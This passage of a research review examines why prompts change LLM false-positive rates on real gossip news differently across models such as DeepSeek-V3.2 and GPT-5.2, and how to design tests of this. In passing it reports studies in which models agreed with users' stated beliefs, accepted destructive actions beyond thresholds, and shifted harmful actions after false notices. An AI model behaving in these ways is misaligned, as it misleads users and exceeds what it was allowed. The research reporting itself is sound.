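The number of runs needed depends on what is being measured. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two OpenAI models compare pairs of answers 50 times each. On average, it took 11 runs for the majority verdict to match the 50-run majority 95% of the time, and 15 for the least stable questions. Finding out which particular articles a prompt corrects would take about that many runs per article. News verdicts at temperature zero may need fewer, because the answers in that study were close in quality and the models ran with their usual randomness. Estimating an average over more than a thousand articles also takes fewer runs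 per article, because much of the noise cancels out.

Running two prompts five times each on Lai's 1,421 real gossip articles, 379 pieces of hard news and 347 fakes would take 21,470 short requests. The fakes should also include hard news, so that thresholds can be compared between genres. Alternating the prompts and spreading the runs over several days would keep busy periods from favouring either prompt.

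Treating five verdicts on one article as verdicts on five articles makes the confidence intervals too narrow. Yorke avoided this by repeatedly drawing random samples of questions, keeping all the runs of each question together, and recalculating the results for each sample.

A third prompt, with an irrelevant sentence about as long as the new wording, would show whether adding text has an effect regardless of its content. Kanaan and colleagues included such a control in their study of false notices. The irrelevant text changed the rate of harmful actions by no more than four percentage points in any of the five models. The warning changed it far more in three of them.

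## Why does a prompt that works on one model fail on another?

The expert-role prompt, P4, corrected 77 of 155 wrong rejections by DeepSeek-V3.2 but only 3 of 33 by GPT-5.2. If P4 worked equally well on both models, chance would produce a difference this large less than once in 10,000 tries.

The two figures still aren't directly comparable, because DeepSeek's comes from the confirmatory test and GPT-5.2's from the small pilot, which used different articles. Rerun noise also inflates both. By the estimate used earlier, rerunning the baseline prompt would have corrected about 38 of DeepSeek's 155 errors and five of GPT-5.2's 33. Subtracting these corrections leaves a gain of 25 percentage points for DeepSeek and a loss of six for GPT-5.2, which reduces the difference between the models from 41 points to 31.

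A fairer comparison would run P0 and P4 on both models, using the 135 gossip articles that both rejected in Lai's first experiment. This would rule out the choice of articles as an explanation.

### Do the two models doubt gossip for different reasons?

P4 might suit DeepSeek's kind of suspicion and not GPT-5.2's. The reasons the models gave don't support this much:

| Reason for rejecting real gossip | DeepSeek-V3.2 (60 cases) | GPT-5.2 (25 cases) |
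|---|---|---|
| Nobody can verify private life | 33% | 36% |
| Distrust of entertainment journalism | 27% | 20% |
| Both | 8% | 4% |
| Neither clearly | 32% | 40% |

Chance alone would produce differences at least this large about three times in four. But with only 25 cases, the true share of private-life objections for GPT-5.2 could be from 20% to 55%. Lai also picked errors that GPT-5.2 kept making, whereas P4 had corrected half of the DeepSeek cases. If persistent errors had a distinctive cause, it should appear more often in the GPT-5.2 column, but no cause clearly does.

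The hard-news results hint at a difference between the models that the coding would miss. GPT-5.2 rejected 12.1% of real hard news and DeepSeek 7.4%, so more of GPT-5.2's suspicion applies to news in general. A prompt that made each model treat gossip exactly like hard news would remove 58% of DeepSeek's wrong rejections of gossip but only 42% of GPT-5.2's. This difference can't be the whole explanation, because the upper limit for P4's correction rate on GPT-5.2 is 24%, well below 42%.

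### Does GPT-5.2 respond less to instructions?

Most of the verdicts that GPT-5.2 changed under P4 went from "real" to "fake". The model may have responded to the prompt in an unhelpful way, but rerun noise could also explain the changes. The pilot can't show whether GPT-5.2 ignored P4 or misapplied it.

*Confirming Our Biases?* (Adas, Tsvilodub and colleagues, 2026) shows that models also differ a lot in how readily they follow the same instruction. The researchers gave six models 160 prompts on ten topics, from abortion to gravity. In each prompt, the user stated a belief. Half then told the model to focus on evidence supporting or challenging that belief before answering a yes-or-no question, while the other half just asked the question. A model whose answers didn't depend on the prompt would agree with the prompt 50% of the time.

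| Model | Followed an instruction to support or challenge | Agreed with a belief the user merely stated |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.6% | 50.3% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 80.6% | 54.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 75.0% | 56.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72.5% | 47.3% |
| Apertus 70B | 67.5% | 51.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58.6% | 51.5% |

The instruction moved Gemini almost four times as far from 50% as it moved Claude. A high figure isn't necessarily good, since obeying "challenge my view" could mean denying that gravity makes objects fall. The measure therefore reflects both how closely a model follows instructions and how readily it abandons a fact.

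Stated beliefs had much weaker effects, significant only for Qwen and GPT-5 Nano. Gemini's 50.3% slightly understates its tendency to agree with the user, because it didn't answer yes or no in 7.6% of these cases. Among its definite answers, 54% agreed with the user.

So how closely a model follows an order is a poor predictor of how it responds to a hint. This matters for the verifiability reminder, P1, which contains a hint and an order. Adas and colleagues didn't test GPT-5.2, but the smaller, related GPT-5 Nano was among the models that followed orders most closely. This is weak evidence against the idea that GPT-5.2 simply ignores instructions.

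Private reasoning could also explain the contrast, since DeepSeek may have used it and GPT-5.2 almost certainly didn't. The cause would then be a setting rather than the model.

Adas and colleagues ran Gemini, GPT-5 Nano and Claude at both medium and high reasoning effort and found no systematic difference in how far prompts swayed them. Raising the effort from medium to high evidently doesn't protect a model from a slanted prompt, but the experiment didn't test the effect of going from no reasoning to some.

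### Do the models have different thresholds?

A model's threshold for saying "fake" could affect how much a prompt helps. Dong and colleagues found that a model's threshold for acting tends to be consistent across different questions. Across 27 models, those that accepted more destructive actions also accepted more slight overshoots on other questions, with a correlation of 0.88. Typical thresholds differed between model families, but size didn't predict the threshold across all the models.

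However, DeepSeek and GPT-5.2 rejected similar shares of real gossip, so similar prompts should have helped both. If the evidence of fakery in real articles follows a normal curve for each model, raising the threshold by 0.3 standard deviations would correct 38% of DeepSeek's errors and 36% of GPT-5.2's. A difference in starting points can't explain P4's raw correction rates, which would require the threshold to move about six times as far in DeepSeek (0.42 standard deviations) as in GPT-5.2 (0.07).

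GPT-5.2 may instead have been less likely to change its verdicts. When Laubrock raised the stated share of AI-written texts from 20% to 80%, the threshold moved in 48 of 72 comparisons. In the other 24 it didn't move, because the model gave nearly every text the same answer at either share. Training also matters. Models with only their initial training moved the threshold just 6% to 51% as far as the change in the stated share would justify.

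In Lai's reruns of the baseline prompt, GPT-5.2 repeated 75% of its rejections and DeepSeek repeated 62%, assuming all 44 pilot articles were past errors. GPT-5.2 may therefore have had fewer borderline cases in which a different prompt could change the verdict, although the difference between the two rates could be due to chance.

### Models with little to correct

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash wrongly rejected about 1% of real gossip, and Lai didn't test the new prompts on either model. The same threshold shift that would halve DeepSeek's false-positive rate would lower Claude's from 1.5% to about 0.5%, so Claude would wrongly reject 14 or 15 fewer of the 1,421 articles. If the prompt also led Claude to reject 1% of the articles it now accepts, those new errors would cancel the reduction.

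This risk applies to prompts meant to reduce bias. Lim, Kim and Whang (2026), in *DeFrame*, tested such prompts on eight open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They paired loaded questions like "Why are males always so logical?" with opposites like "Why are females always so emotional?" and measured how often the models gave harmful answers. The gap in the table is the rate of harmful answers to positively worded questions minus the rate for negatively worded ones.

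| Model | Harmful answers, original prompt | With the role of an unbiased person | With an explanation before the answer | Gap in points: original → role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6.2% | 6.2% | 7.2% | 5.4 → 6.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.7% | 3.7% | 9.5% | 3.1 → 3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3.7% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.3 → 2.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.7% | 4.7% | 3.1% | 2.6 → 2.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 3.8% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 1.7 → 2.3 |
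| Gemma-3-4B | 2.1% | 0.7% | 4.2% | 2.4 → 0.1 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.8% | 0.5% | 2.8% | 0.9 → 0.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.9% | 4.2% | 3.8% | 3.3 → 3.8 |

Asking for an explanation first made every Llama and Gemma model worse and every Qwen model better. Gemma-3-12B, which had almost nothing to correct, gave more than three times as many harmful answers.

The role prompt lowered the average rate of harmful answers from 3.9% to 3.2%, but the average gap between the two wordings stayed at 2.8 points and widened in four models. P4 could likewise reduce false positives on news without removing the difference between gossip and hard news. If it halved DeepSeek's false positives on both, DeepSeek would still reject real gossip 2.4 times as often as real hard news.

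Lim and colleagues designed a method, DeFrame, to close such gaps. The model answers the question, rewrites it with the opposite wording, writes a guideline that covers both versions, and then revises its answer. DeFrame shrank the gap in all eight models, to an average of 1.1 points, though only from 3.3 to 2.9 in Mistral-7B.

On multiple-choice questions about stereotypes, DeFrame cut the gap by 92% on average. But Lim and colleagues used only ambiguous questions, for which "unknown" is always correct, and DeFrame's guideline recommends "unknown" when evidence is insufficient. A model that answered "unknown" too readily would have scored just as well.

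### Size, training and detail

Developers can't choose prompts by model size alone, because larger models don't always resist bias better. In *The Bias is in the Details*, Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025) gave 45 models 220 decision scenarios, written with psychologists to provoke eight human biases. They varied the details and the amount of guidance in each scenario and collected more than 2.8 million answers. Average rates of biased answers ranged from 17.8% for OpenAI's o4-mini to 57.3% for the smallest Qwen2.5 model.

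Model size helped up to a point. Qwen2.5's rate fell from 57% at 0.5 billion parameters to 31% at 32 billion, and was still 31% at 72 billion. But size explained at most about 20% of the variation in resistance to any one bias, and less than 1% for stereotype-based judgments.

Training can make a model better at avoiding one bias and worse at avoiding another than a model of the same size. Cogito's 70-billion-parameter model, which derives from Llama, avoided framing bias more often than Llama 3.1 70B (79% versus 59%) but avoided overattribution much less often (47% versus 83%). Overattribution means blaming someone's character when circumstances could explain their behaviour.

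Reasoning models did better mainly on framing. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning avoided framing bias 69% of the time, compared with 36% for the ordinary version. This is consistent with the result on reasoning effort. The framing scenarios often have an answer the model can calculate, such as whether an 11% death rate is better than an 83% success rate, but calculation doesn't help a model disregard a user's instruction to argue one side. On overattribution, a reasoning version of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model did worse than the ordinary one (44% versus 63%).

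More detailed prompts also had mixed effects. Across all the models, resistance to availability bias, the tendency to overrate risks that come easily to mind, rose from 72% with the least detailed prompt to 87% with a more detailed one, but resistance to overattribution fell from 67% to as low as 52%. Knipper and colleagues suggest that the extra detail drew attention to the misleading parts of the overattribution scenarios. P1 might backfire similarly, because telling the model not to assume that a celebrity story is unverifiable also raises that possibility.

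These scores are rough because software inferred each model's choice from its free text, and irrelevant answers counted as resistance to bias. The models also date from early 2025 or before. Still, scoring errors are unlikely to explain the large differences between models.

### Do good prompts transfer?

Lai chose P4 because it did best on DeepSeek, so a weaker result on other models is likely. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) tested the same kind of choice on a larger scale, taking the best chess-puzzle prompt for each of seven models and giving it unchanged to seven others. Accuracy rose in 31 of the 49 pairings, fell in 16 and stayed the same in two. One prompt raised accuracy on all seven other models. The prompt with the largest gain on its own model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, lowered accuracy on five of the seven others.

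*Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points* (2026) cites several earlier studies with similar results. In one, models' rankings of the same prompts had an agreement score of only 0.24, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings. In another, the best prompt templates didn't transfer even between models in the same family.

Not every task shows this pattern. *PILAPS* (2026), a bilingual test of how well models understand implied meaning, reports no significant effect of prompt wording on accuracy and no sign that the effect of wording depended on where a model came from. Researchers therefore have to test whether models respond differently to prompts about news rather than assume that they do.

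### Designing a test

A sound test would use all eight combinations of the reminder, the claim instruction and the expert role, with each either present or absent. Four of these prompts are Lai's P0 to P3, and the other four add only the role sentence to those. All eight should include the question of whether the article is real or fake, which is missing from P4.

The role's average effect is then easy to calculate:

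effect of the role = average false-positive rate of the four prompts with it − average of the four without it

The design also shows whether one change alters the effect of another. *Investigating the Influence of Prompt and Response Languages on LLM Content Generation* (2026) gives an example from a 2 × 2 experiment on five models. Answers in Norwegian were about 224 words shorter than answers in English when the prompt was in English, but about 76 words longer when the prompt was in Norwegian. Averaging over both prompts would have hidden this reversal.

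To find out whether a prompt works differently on two models, researchers need to test that difference directly:

model-by-prompt interaction = fall in model A's false-positive rate − fall in model B's

A significant result for one model and a non-significant result for another don't show that the prompt affects them differently. Suppose a prompt lowers the rate by 5 points in one model and 3 in the other, each with a margin of error of 4 points. Only the first result is significant, but the two effects differ by 2 points, with a margin of error of about 5.7 points.

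A comparison in percentage points would make almost any useful prompt look specific to DeepSeek, because Claude's rate starts at 1.5% and can't fall by 5 points. Comparing changes in z-scores, which are also used to calculate d' and c, avoids most of this problem.

The number of articles depends on the smallest effect worth finding. For a fall from 17.5% to 12.5%, with an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, the standard formula for two independent samples is:

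n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.175 × 0.825 + 0.125 × 0.875] ÷ (0.175 − 0.125)² ≈ 800 per prompt

Comparing two prompts takes fewer articles when both are tested on the same ones. If 9% of verdicts on real articles change from fake to real and 4% change the other way, about 400 articles are enough to detect the difference.

| What the test should detect | Separate articles for each condition | Same articles in every condition |
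|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate falls from 17.5% to 12.5% in one model | 800 | 400 |
| That fall in one model and no change in another | 1,700 | 800 |
| Recall on fakes falls from 51.3% to 46.3% in one model | 1,600 | 500 |

The last column assumes that 13% of verdicts on real articles and 16% of those on fakes change between prompts, and that the two models' changes are unrelated. Lai's 1,421 real gossip articles would be plenty for a paired test, but the 347 fakes are too few to detect a five-point loss of recall reliably.

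Testing the three changes in every combination saves effort because each article helps measure all three. If each of the eight prompts were given 200 different articles, every change could be assessed by comparing 800 articles with it to 800 without it. Measuring how the changes interact, or whether their effects differ between models, would take more articles.

Each change also needs several wordings, perhaps three, assigned to articles at random. With only one wording, nobody could tell whether expert roles help in general or only that particular sentence does. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) reports that, after rewording, fresh estimates of persona effects gave better predictions in all six pairs of models tested.

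Researchers should publish the articles, prompt wordings, number of runs and main comparison before they begin. Testing three prompt changes and their combinations means testing seven effects per model, or 14 for two models. If no prompt had any effect and the tests were independent, there would be a 51% chance that at least one effect looked significant at the 5% level.

A general claim about language models would need tests on many more than two models. *PILAPS* repeats its analysis with each model left out in turn, a useful check that no single model produced its main result.

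Nobody seems to have rerun Lai's prompts on models released later in 2026. Lai warns that the genre gap and the benefit of prompting may change as models and services do. The results describe DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.2 as they were in early 2026 and may not hold even for those models' direct successors.
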